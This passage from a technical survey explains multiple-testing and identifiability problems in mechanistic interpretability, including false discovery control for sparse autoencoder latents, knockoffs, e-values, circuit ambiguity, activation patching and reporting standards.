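Without a correction, we would reject six nulls. Bonferroni rejects one. Benjamini-Hochberg finds the last p-value at or below its own cut-off, which is the fourth, and rejects that null and every null above it in the list. It therefore rejects the third null, even though its p-value of 0.017 is above its cut-off of 0.015.

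We can see why by applying a cut-off of 0.019 to all ten tests. On average, at most 10 × 0.019 = 0.19 true nulls would have p-values below it. Four of the ten p-values are below it, so we estimate that 0.19/4, or 4.75%, of these discoveries are false. With a cut-off of 0.045, the estimate is 0.45/6, or 7.5%, which is over the target.

The 5% is an average over repetitions of the whole study, so any one list may contain a larger share of false positives. It also applies only to the whole list, so if a researcher keeps just the ten latents with the most interesting labels, far more than 5% of those ten could be false positives.

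Carlson argues that latents depend on one another in ways too complicated for the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee, which covers only independence and certain kinds of positive dependence. His alternative limits the probability of making k or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses k, and uses resampling to estimate how the test statistics vary together. With k = 10 and a 5% level, a large enough sample gives at least a 95% chance of no more than nine false discoveries, however long the list of discoveries is.

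Carlson uses latents to study people rather than models. In one application, Carlson uses them to identify the concepts in participants' written answers to a survey experiment, then tests whether the treatment changed how often each concept appears. In data from three economics papers, the method recovered known findings and added new ones.

### Comparing each latent with a fake copy

Knockoffs, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015, control the false discovery rate without calculating a p-value for each latent. As in a conditional randomisation test, the null is that a latent carries no information about the label beyond what the other latents already provide. The method has five steps:

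1. Record how strongly each latent responds to each labelled sentence.
2. Make a fake copy of every latent without looking at the labels. The copies must have the same correlations with one another as the originals do, and each copy must be correlated with the other latents just as its original is. Strictly, swapping any originals with their copies must leave the joint distribution unchanged.
3. Fit one model that predicts the label from all the originals and copies together.
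4. For each latent, calculate W, the size of the original's weight minus the size of the copy's weight.
5. Find the smallest threshold τ above zero that satisfies the condition below, and select every latent with W ≥ τ.

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −τ) / (number of latents with W ≥ τ) ≤ target rate

Each copy must match its original's correlations with the other latents, because an irrelevant latent can look useful when it is correlated with a relevant one. Suppose a latent for "film" is often active in the same sentences as a latent for "terrible". Compared with random noise, the "film" latent would seem to predict bad reviews. Its copy is just as closely correlated with the "terrible" latent, so the comparison is fair.

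An irrelevant latent is indistinguishable from its copy, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of copies that exceed their originals by at least τ therefore estimates how many irrelevant originals exceed their copies by the same margin. The large rises served the same purpose in Burns and colleagues' One-Shot Feature Test.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method selects either at least ten latents or none when the target is 10%. It is therefore poorly suited to a behaviour with only three latents.

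### The 129 sentiment latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to an autoencoder with 32,768 latents at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Reliable estimates of the correlations between latents require more sentences than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents.

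The formula limits how many copies can have outscored their latents by at least the same margin. If N latents had W ≤ −0.158, then (1 + N)/129 ≤ 0.1, so 1 + N ≤ 12.9 and N is at most 11. Chance produces a few strongly negative values among irrelevant latents, and the method relies on these values to estimate its errors. Enkhbayar instead interprets latents with such values as actively misleading.

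According to Enkhbayar, researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. But the theorem limits only the average share of false discoveries over repeated studies to 10%, and only if the copies have the right distribution. These copies do not, because Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which produces negative values and almost never an exact zero. A latent's activation is never negative and is often exactly zero. One of the top ten latents, for example, was active on only 5% of the sentences. Swapping an original with its copy would therefore visibly change the data.

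The estimate may still be roughly right, because the weights in a simple predictive model depend largely on the variables' averages and correlations, which the copies match. A simulation with known relevant latents could check this, but the experiments do not include one. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a review of open problems, lists generating powerful knockoffs for complex data as unfinished work. It also describes research into whether the error rate holds when the variables' distribution is unknown or wrong, provided the model linking them to the label is accurate. For latents and sentiment, we have no guarantee that either the assumed distribution or the model is accurate.

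The copies are random, and Enkhbayar used a single random seed. Another seed would give a somewhat different list, and we don't know how many of the 129 latents would appear on both lists.

Two of the paper's other results add little support. A classifier reached 77.4% accuracy, but this was measured on the same sentences used to train it. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the classifier used only the selected latents or all the originals and copies. Enkhbayar also reports that the average W of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, with a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of 1.79. But selecting latents by W guarantees a gap in W. If we drew random numbers from a normal distribution and split off the top quarter, the same formulas would give a ratio of about 2.0 and a standardised difference of about 2.7.

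The null hypothesis also concerns only the label in the dataset, so a latent that responds just to "terrible" would be a correct discovery even if Pythia never used it to classify sentiment. It could also be a correct discovery in an untrained network, where Heap and colleagues found latents that respond to single words.

Failing to select a latent only means failing to reject its null, so it does not follow that about 75% of the latents examined carry no task-relevant signal, as Enkhbayar concludes. If two latents both respond to "terrible", each adds nothing once we know the other, so the null is true for both even though both carry information about sentiment. Strong correlations also force the copies to resemble their originals closely, which makes real differences harder to detect.

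Enkhbayar's counts suggest a larger share of relevant latents. W was positive for 332 of the 512 latents, so it was negative for at most 180. If W is positive and negative equally often for irrelevant latents, at most about 180 of the 332 positive values can belong to them. That leaves at least about 150 relevant latents, or 30% of the total, and there could be more because W can also be negative for relevant latents. A list of 129 latents with a 10% false discovery rate would contain only about 116 relevant ones.

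The percentages also describe only the most active 1.6% of the autoencoder's latents. Enkhbayar filtered the latents without using the labels, so the filter does not raise the false discovery rate, but it can remove rare latents that matter. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports that ranking latents by how often they fire selected latents that were always on, and that the top word for each was "the".

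### Testing units in groups

Testing one unit at a time can miss redundant units, like the two latents for "terrible". *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) addresses this by testing groups first. Its method, CUTTIE, uses one set of data to arrange a layer's units in a tree, with correlated units close together. It then uses a separate set to test whether the whole layer carries information about the target. If this test rejects the null hypothesis, CUTTIE tests the two main branches and continues down each branch as long as it rejects the null there.

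The significance level for each group is proportional to the group's size. In a layer of 32 units with an overall level of 0.05, a group of eight is tested at 0.0125 and a single unit at 0.0016. This keeps the family-wise error rate for the whole tree at or below 5% if each p-value is valid.

Valid p-values for this kind of null always depend on assumptions. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that, for continuous data, a test that keeps its false-positive rate under every possible distribution cannot have more power than random guessing. Knockoffs avoid this limit by requiring that we know how the latents are distributed. CUTTIE predicts both the target and the group's scores from the remaining units and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated, so it relies on those predictions being accurate enough.

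In a simulation with 32 units, 16 of which detected DNA patterns that affected the target, CUTTIE's family-wise error rate stayed close to 5%. Picking the highest-scoring units led to at least one wrong choice in almost every repetition. When some irrelevant patterns tended to occur alongside relevant ones, testing each unit separately with a Bonferroni correction also led to wrong choices in almost every repetition, given enough data. These tests correctly rejected the null hypothesis that the irrelevant units had no association with the target, but they didn't test whether those units added anything to the relevant ones.

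The researchers then applied CUTTIE to a network that predicts which stretches of zebrafish DNA are active in each of 12 cell types. It selected 112 of 352 units, with a family-wise error rate of at most 2.5% over five layers. Several selected units matched known DNA patterns for the right cell types. The scores measured how much each unit contributed to the network's predictions, so the result is stronger evidence of what the network uses than Enkhbayar's.

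### Betting on many latents at once

An e-value measures evidence, is never negative, and averages at most 1 if the null is true. The capital in Asiaee's betting method is one example. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes an e-value as the return on a one-dollar bet against the null. The reciprocal of a p-value is not a fair return on such a bet, because it resembles the return on a bet chosen after seeing the result.

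The e-BH procedure is the e-value counterpart of Benjamini-Hochberg. With K hypotheses and a target rate α, we find the largest k for which the k largest e-values are all at least K/(αk), and reject those k nulls. For example, to select 20 latents out of 1,000 at a 10% target, we need each of the 20 to have an e-value of at least 500. The false discovery rate stays at or below α however the tests depend on each other, so Carlson's objection to Benjamini-Hochberg doesn't apply to e-BH.

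Researchers can convert p-values to e-values, but this loses a lot of power. A standard formula is E = κp^(κ − 1), where the researcher chooses κ between 0 and 1 in advance. An e-value of 500 requires a p-value of 0.000001 with κ = 0.5, or about 0.00008 with κ = 0.1. Ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg would accept p-values as large as 0.002 for the same 20 discoveries. Constructing the e-values directly is usually better.

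Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a poster at an ICML 2026 workshop, gives each latent an e-value that grows or shrinks as the researcher compares runs with and without that latent. The e-BH procedure then selects latents from the whole set. As with Asiaee's method, the researcher can stop at any sample size. The null hypothesis is that the model does not need the latent, so rejecting it is evidence about the model rather than about a dataset label.

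Evidence of how much e-BH helps on large models has to come from a related problem. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, a Google DeepMind study, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to search for patterns in the behaviour of other models, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. Several existing search methods let the searching model judge its own findings. Madras and colleagues tested each reported pattern again with 100 new queries and estimated that these methods had false discovery rates between about 40% and 95%.

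They then split each method's queries evenly between the search and fresh tests of what it had found, and applied e-BH. This brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target, though it was higher on some tasks. The number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average. This is partly because e-BH requires an upper limit on the number of hypotheses before the search begins, and a limit that is too high makes the test stricter than necessary. Their own method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. To keep that number from depending too closely on lucky results, its basic version shows the searching model only a rough category for the evidence so far. DISCO made more true discoveries than the comparable methods with the same target.

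### Concept labels and circuit edges

Naming a unit is also a multiple-testing problem, because if someone compares it with thousands of concepts and keeps the best match, that concept may have scored highest by chance. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) bounds how far the measured similarity can exceed the true similarity for any concept on the list, including the one chosen as the best match.

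Checking more concepts increases the margin of error surprisingly little. Suppose the similarity is an average of scores between 0 and 1 over 10,000 independent images. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured value for one concept chosen in advance will exceed the true value by at most 0.012, with 95% confidence. A Bonferroni correction for 10,000 concepts only doubles this margin, to 0.025. A label that matches well on this many images is unlikely to have scored well just because many concepts were tested, though a better concept may be missing from the list.

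Some researchers test every pairing of a unit and a concept. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) looks for units in models of tabular data that respond to particular concepts, and applies a Bonferroni correction. It calculates p-values by assuming that scores are independent across units, which is doubtful because units in a layer are often correlated. *ConceptTracer* (2026) describes an interactive tool that calculates p-values for any pair and by default displays those significant at the 0.05 level. With 200 units and 100 concepts there are 20,000 pairs, so without a correction we would expect about 1,000 to appear by chance.

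Testing for association can also select latents that have little effect when changed. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) found this after using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to select latents in four language models.

For circuit edges, researchers have measured error rates but not guaranteed them. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared three search methods on 16 small synthetic transformers whose circuits are known:

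| Method | False edges per model | Share of all errors that were missed edges |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 81% |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.54 | 75% |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.85 | 72% |

All three methods missed true edges more often than they added false ones. These averages come from small models built around a known circuit, and nobody can check false edges the same way in a trained language model.

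*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This reduces random errors but doesn't hold the error rate to a chosen level. If each of three independent searches wrongly kept an unneeded edge 5% of the time, the edge would appear in at least two of them 0.7% of the time. In a model with as many edges as GPT-2 Small, that could still leave over 200 false edges. Repeating the search also wouldn't remove an error that has the same cause in every run.

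Maleki and colleagues warn that many findings in mechanistic interpretability rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement. They call on statisticians to develop multiple-testing methods for validating circuits when researchers screen thousands of neurons. e-BH could in principle be used for this, but it would require strong evidence for every selected edge. Selecting a circuit of 100 edges from GPT-2 Small's 32,491 at a target false discovery rate of 10% would take an e-value of about 3,250 for each one.

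## What can a passed test fail to show?

With enough data, a researcher can make a confidence interval very narrow and still draw the wrong conclusion about how a model works. The interval may describe a different quantity from the one in the claim, as when someone cites a probe's accuracy as evidence that a network uses the information the probe finds. Or the explanation may not be identifiable, meaning that incompatible explanations fit all the evidence an experiment could ever produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates these two problems from sampling error, which more data reduces, and from the case where none of the explanations considered fits well.

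### Observing a latent and changing it

Researchers usually find latents by running ordinary prompts and observing which latents' activity rises and falls with some behaviour. Then they intervene on those latents by ablating them or by steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues proved that these observations do not, in general, determine what the intervention will do.

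Suppose a layer has two activations, x1 and x2, that are equal on every prompt, and the output always equals their shared value. At least three rules for the rest of the network would fit:

| Rule for the output | Output when x1 = x2 = x | Effect of raising x1 alone by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x2 | x | 0 |
| x1 | x | +1 |
| 6·x2 − 5·x1 | x | −5 |

Because x1 and x2 never differ in these prompts, any correlation, significance test or probe based on them gives the same result under all three rules. We could add any multiple of (x1 − x2) to the rule without changing the observations, so the effect of raising x1 could be any number. Adding more prompts in which x1 and x2 are equal would not help.

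Proposition 1 of Guo and colleagues generalises this example. If an intervention's average change to the activations lies partly in a direction in which they never vary, the observations are compatible with every possible effect, positive or negative. As in the impossibility theorem for attribution scores, the proof constructs models that produce identical observations but respond differently to the intervention. Limiting how quickly the slope can change doesn't rule these models out, because the term added to construct them is linear and so has a constant slope.

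The proposition covers only what we can learn by observation. Anyone with access to the network's weights can calculate its slope in every direction. The proposition also requires that the activations never vary in the direction concerned. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, each group of comparable prompts contained at most eleven prompts, so the activations within a group varied in at most ten directions. More prompts might have revealed variation in other directions, so part of the uncertainty came from small samples.

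### Why a probe mispredicts an intervention

Guo and colleagues propose measuring the first-order intervention effect instead. For each prompt, they multiply the change the intervention makes to each activation by the output's gradient with respect to that activation, and add up the products. They then average these sums over prompts. This takes one gradient calculation per prompt.

A linear probe makes its own prediction, which is the slope it fitted across prompts multiplied by the average change in whatever it reads. Guo and colleagues prove that the two predictions differ by exactly three terms:

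probe's prediction − first-order intervention effect = slope error + omitted-activation error − covariance

Each row of this table, adapted from examples in their appendix, isolates one term:

| Activations across prompts | Output | Intervention | Probe's prediction | First-order intervention effect | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | Slope error |
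| x1 = x2 | x2 | Add 1 to x1 | 1 | 0 | Omitted activation |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Covariance |

In the first row, the probe's line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both. In the second, x2 rises whenever x1 does, so the probe attributes x2's effect to x1, but the intervention moves only x1. This is common with latents, because a probe may read a latent at one position in the text while the intervention changes it at many. In the third, ablation makes a large change on prompts where the activation is high and none where it is already zero. The model is also more sensitive on the high-activation prompts, and the probe doesn't capture this because it multiplies two averages.

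The third row also shows a weakness of the first-order intervention effect. Setting the activation to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, so the true average effect is −0.5, as the probe predicts. The gradient overshoots because it extrapolates the slope at 2 down to 0. Guo and colleagues therefore had to check how well gradients predict full ablations in real models.

### Gradients and probes in four models

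The experiments used one sparse autoencoder for each of four language models, on tasks such as naming the language of a country. Each ablation targeted a single latent, and the recorded result was whether the log-probability of the answer rose or fell. The table shows how often each method predicted the right direction, excluding ablations that had no effect. Its last column comes from steering and compares the sizes of the two predictions.

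| Model | Right sign: gradient | Right sign: probe | First-order intervention effect as a share of the probe's coefficient (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 3.2% |

Guessing would give the right sign about half the time. The probes did worse because they read only the last position in the prompt. If a latent was inactive there, the probe predicted no change, and Guo and colleagues counted that as an error. They also tried probes that read an average over all positions, which almost always predicted some change. The predicted sign still differed from the sign of the first-order intervention effect in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average. A better probe would therefore narrow the gap in the table without making probes reliable.

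The gradient predicted the response to small steering steps almost perfectly. Among latents chosen for their large probe coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the measured response. When the steering step was five times the latent's highest observed activation, however, the measured response differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most latents.

The difference between a latent's association with a task and its effect on the output matters when a researcher chooses latents. Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent most strongly associated with the task barely changed this probability, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd by association raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues selected this example after seeing their results, but a comparison on held-out prompts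 agrees with it. Sets of up to ten latents chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task.

### Two circuits with no errors

Even an exact measurement of what one component does may leave open which mechanism produces a behaviour, because a network can have several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a very small case. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1. Y therefore always equals X. To test a circuit, we set every node outside it to 0. The table shows the output of the full network and of the four possible circuits:

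| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four circuits make no errors on ordinary inputs (the first two columns). If we prefer the smallest, two remain: A alone and B alone. No further preference of this kind can choose between them, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

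Interventions on single nodes can distinguish these circuits. If we set A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes, which the preference for small circuits had eliminated, matches the network in every column. Setting A to the value it would have on another input is an interchange intervention, so interchange intervention accuracy also distinguishes the circuits.

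Suppose components A and B can each produce a behaviour alone. An ordinary faithfulness test would pass a circuit containing only A, however many prompts we used, and its faithfulness score would be correct. But if an engineer concluded that A produces the behaviour and removed it, the behaviour would continue because of B. Researchers have found that ablating an important component of a trained network sometimes has little effect because other components compensate. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023.

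### Patching one component at a time

In the two-node example, we only had to decide which nodes belong to the circuit. Single interventions are less informative about how components combine, the subject of *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026). Researchers often patch one attention head, measure its effect, and reuse that number when describing the rest of the circuit, which assumes that the effect would be the same if another head changed.

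Suppose head A feeds head B, and their outputs are a and b. On the original prompt both are 0. When we patch A, B recomputes its output and b becomes equal to a. When we patch B, a stays at 0. Consider two rules for the model's score Y:

Y = a + b

Y = a + b + 5a(b − a)

The extra term is zero whenever b = a or a = 0, so patching one head at a time cannot distinguish the rules. If we patch both heads, with a = 1 and b = 2, the first rule gives 3 and the second gives 8.

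Kadu and colleagues calculated how much single patches miss when every connection is a straight-line function like this one. A polynomial of up to third degree in two outputs has ten coefficients, and single patches determine only seven independent combinations of them, so they miss 30%. With five heads, there are 56 coefficients and single patches determine 16 combinations, so they miss 71.4%. Single patches miss less with other kinds of connection, and with idealised softmax connections they miss no polynomial interactions.

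The problem was milder in trained models. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs on GPT-2 Small and two Qwen models, patching the outputs of pairs of attention layers. In principle, single patches could always distinguish the rules they considered. But in 171 of the runs, the interaction they predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both outputs together than when they patched one. More data would help here, but joint patching is much more efficient.

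To test directly whether B's effect carries over when A changes, we can combine four runs:

T = Y(A and B changed) − Y(A changed, B held) − Y(B changed) + Y(neither changed)

T is zero if the two effects add. With a = 1 and b = 2, T is 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0 under the first rule and 8 − (−4) − 2 + 0 = 10 under the second. Ordinary patching does not include the first two runs, because it never changes both heads and never holds B fixed while A changes.

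Kadu and colleagues applied this to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. They changed the heads that suppress the repeated name and checked whether the effect of the name movers stayed the same. In the median run it shifted by 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest shift within a run was typically 17.4%. In a replication on 24 new prompts, the shifts stayed within preregistered limits. They still call the result exploratory because the shifts for unrelated heads were too close to numerical noise for the planned comparison.

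The result shows only how the two heads' outputs combine, because the experimenters fixed the name mover's output in every run. According to the published account of the circuit, the earlier heads work by changing what the name movers attend to, and this test does not cover that step. For patching in general, Kadu and colleagues conclude that a single patch measures a head's effect in the setting tested, and that anyone who reuses the number after changing another head needs the two extra runs.

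### Counting every explanation of a small network

The two-node network was built to have two pathways. To find out how common such ambiguity is in trained networks, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

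They tried every possible circuit, deleting the rest of the network each time, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label its units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the units' activations. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent labellings each, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". They took two such algorithms and looked for places in the network that could hold their intermediate results. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so even this stricter standard could not determine which algorithm the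 network used.

Some of these explanations are nearly the same, because two circuits count as different if they differ by one connection. The number of truly different explanations is smaller than the totals. But the search missed some labellings because it never assigned one gate to several units.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to about 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit labelling. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates made no significant further difference. This is some reason to expect less ambiguity in models that must use the same units for many tasks.

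Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers. The problem therefore persists with realistic data. But those layers have only three units each, so the experiment provides little evidence about large models. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ, but argue that someone would have to show why.

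### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

In a large network, an algorithm's intermediate result is unlikely to be stored in a few particular units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map to rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates, then make interchange interventions on some of those coordinates instead of on units. If the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap, those coordinates appear to hold the intermediate result. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

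Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
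- The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

If each input leaves a distinct trace in the activations, a sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table. For any combination of inputs, it can supply an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires, regardless of how the network computes its answers. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. They prove that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

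So the researchers tried to learn such maps, including for networks with random weights, which the theorem does not cover because they do not perform the task. One small network's task was to decide whether two pairs of inputs were both equal or both unequal. The most flexible map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on this network before any training. For IOI, flexible maps reached nearly 100% on held-out sentences in untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models do not learn the task even with full training.

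Linear maps, by contrast, became more accurate as the 410-million-parameter model was trained, and came close to 100% only at the end. Flexible maps also had limits in practice. One candidate algorithm for the small network began by copying the first input, and no map matched it much more than half the time, probably because the maps were too small.

High accuracy with a flexible map is weak evidence unless the same search does clearly worse on random networks. Requiring a linear map avoids the problem in these experiments. But it assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found exceptions. They see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

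### Which claims does each kind of evidence support?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many disputes of this kind arise because researchers do not say what sort of causal claim they are making. They use a classification by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case). Their example is a language model's refusal to answer harmful requests:

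| Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activations predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work against new ways of tricking the model |
| On one prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that run | The same change works on other prompts |

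On this view, activation patching shows that changing certain components is enough to change the behaviour, but not that those components are necessary or that no others could do the same. Steering likewise shows that a direction can control behaviour, but not that the model uses that direction to represent a concept such as honesty.

Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder only had to reconstruct activations, separate latents for speech and music would do no better than latents that blended the two. Training for sparsity rules out some blends but does not guarantee a unique set of latents. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the data provide no way to separate them.

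Some researchers consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without additional controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for claims about specified activations, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with those activations changed. The view is more convincing for claims about concepts, because nobody can rerun a prompt with "less honesty" without first knowing which activations represent honesty.

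Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That figure depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" as causal, and some of the papers may have used them more loosely.

### Narrowing the set of explanations

Some researchers doubt that an explanation has to be unique. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for judging interpretability by its results on well-chosen practical tasks. If an explanation predicts and controls the model, it may not matter that others fit too. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over to real use only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it and then fail in real use. In the two-node network, the circuit with A alone predicts every ordinary output but is useless for switching the behaviour off.

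Another response is to prefer simpler explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this mainly when the class of explanations is too flexible. For example, restricting explanations to linear maps did separate trained networks from random ones. Preferring simpler explanations works less well when the network has redundant pathways. In the two-node network, this preference eliminated the only circuit that survived the interventions, and Méloux and colleagues found that it could not single out one explanation in the exhaustive searches.

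Richer interventions are the better remedy for redundant pathways. If at least one candidate matches the network exactly, adding interventions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. It is hard to know which interventions to add, because a backup pathway in a language model may be active only on certain prompts. The XOR network still had 159 candidate placements after interchange interventions.

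When several explanations remain, researchers can report all of them. If the two-node network is tested only on ordinary inputs, the right conclusion is that either pathway is sufficient and the data favour neither. Researchers can still make a firm claim if the explanations have something in common. For example, all three error-free circuits contain A or B, so removing both nodes must change the output.

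Nobody can list every circuit that fits a language model, so a report based on repeated searches, like those in *CIRCUS*, may leave out some alternatives.

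## Should interpretability papers have to report error rates?

Asiaee notes that researchers usually summarise an intervention experiment with a single number. If a circuit recovers 87% of a model's score, readers can't tell from that figure how often the same procedure would give a wrong circuit a score that high. Several groups have proposed reporting standards that would disclose this error rate, or at least the assumptions behind the score. Others doubt that hypothesis testing is the right standard for such a young field.

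### What papers report now

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited papers on mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They checked whether the papers stated their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would single out the claimed explanation. The published account of the IOI circuit, for example, depends on the assumption that patching does not activate a parallel pathway. They did not check for error rates, so the audit documents a related omission.

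For the first ten papers, one person coded four things:

| Question | Result for ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly and 8 by implication; none named the basis for it |
| Does the main text state the assumptions behind the claim? | None in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all |
| Does the paper include a test that could prove the claim wrong? | None; 3 had a partial sensitivity analysis |
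| Does the paper treat a score such as faithfulness as enough to support the causal claim? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no |

The two papers that avoided this last mistake both set out to criticise existing methods. In one, Makelov and colleagues patched what looked like the right direction in a model's activations and got the expected change in behaviour. They then got the same change by patching a direction at right angles to it.

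Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, who saw only each paper's abstract and basic details. They found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30, but this means little because an abstract would rarely mention one. Between 19 and 26 papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how the coders' disagreements are settled. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, and Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand. The audit is therefore good evidence that some prominent papers leave out their assumptions, but it doesn't reliably show how common this is.

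Under the stricter count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders made the substitution, compared with two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published work on the failures of patching had made researchers more careful.

Some reporting rules already exist. A submission checklist reproduced in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) includes questions about whether the main results come with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, and which source of variation these capture. The second question matters because, according to the paper's subtitle, pipeline choices dominate the variance of automatic explanation scores, so an error bar that reflects only the sample of texts could be far too short. But an author could complete the checklist without reporting how often the method finds a circuit or concept that isn't there.

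### What the proposals would require

Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, and to list its assumptions in a numbered section. Authors would also test each main assumption, show how the conclusion changes if it fails, or say what finding would count against it. These requirements would expose many identifiability problems, but authors could meet them without reporting any error rates.

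*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a broader report. For a circuit that completes years, the authors would specify the prompts, the interventions whose results the circuit should predict, the kinds of circuit they considered and their measure of error. They would then report:

- the error that remains even with the best circuit
- whether other circuits fit equally well
- how much the result varies across prompts, seeds and analysis choices
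- how it compares with a suitable null, such as random networks
- whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic

An author could still choose a task that favours a preferred explanation, but readers could see the choice. The evidence for the procedure is that some apparent findings from probes shrank or disappeared when researchers made comparisons with random networks. Nobody has yet shown that papers following the whole procedure make fewer false claims.

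*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) proposes a stricter sequence called Predict-Intervene-Validate. The researcher first derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism and registers it before generating any test data. The researcher then intervenes on the mechanism at several strengths, with controls, and finally checks whether the claim holds in new conditions without adjusting any settings.

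Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, which are simple networks that read a sequence one step at a time. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their registered thresholds. For the proposed mechanism, the registered rule had a sensitivity of 92.0% on 300 newly trained models, and 97.8% of its positive results were correct. All 393 interventions broke the mechanism as predicted, and the claim held in all 160 trials at 12.5 times the original scale.

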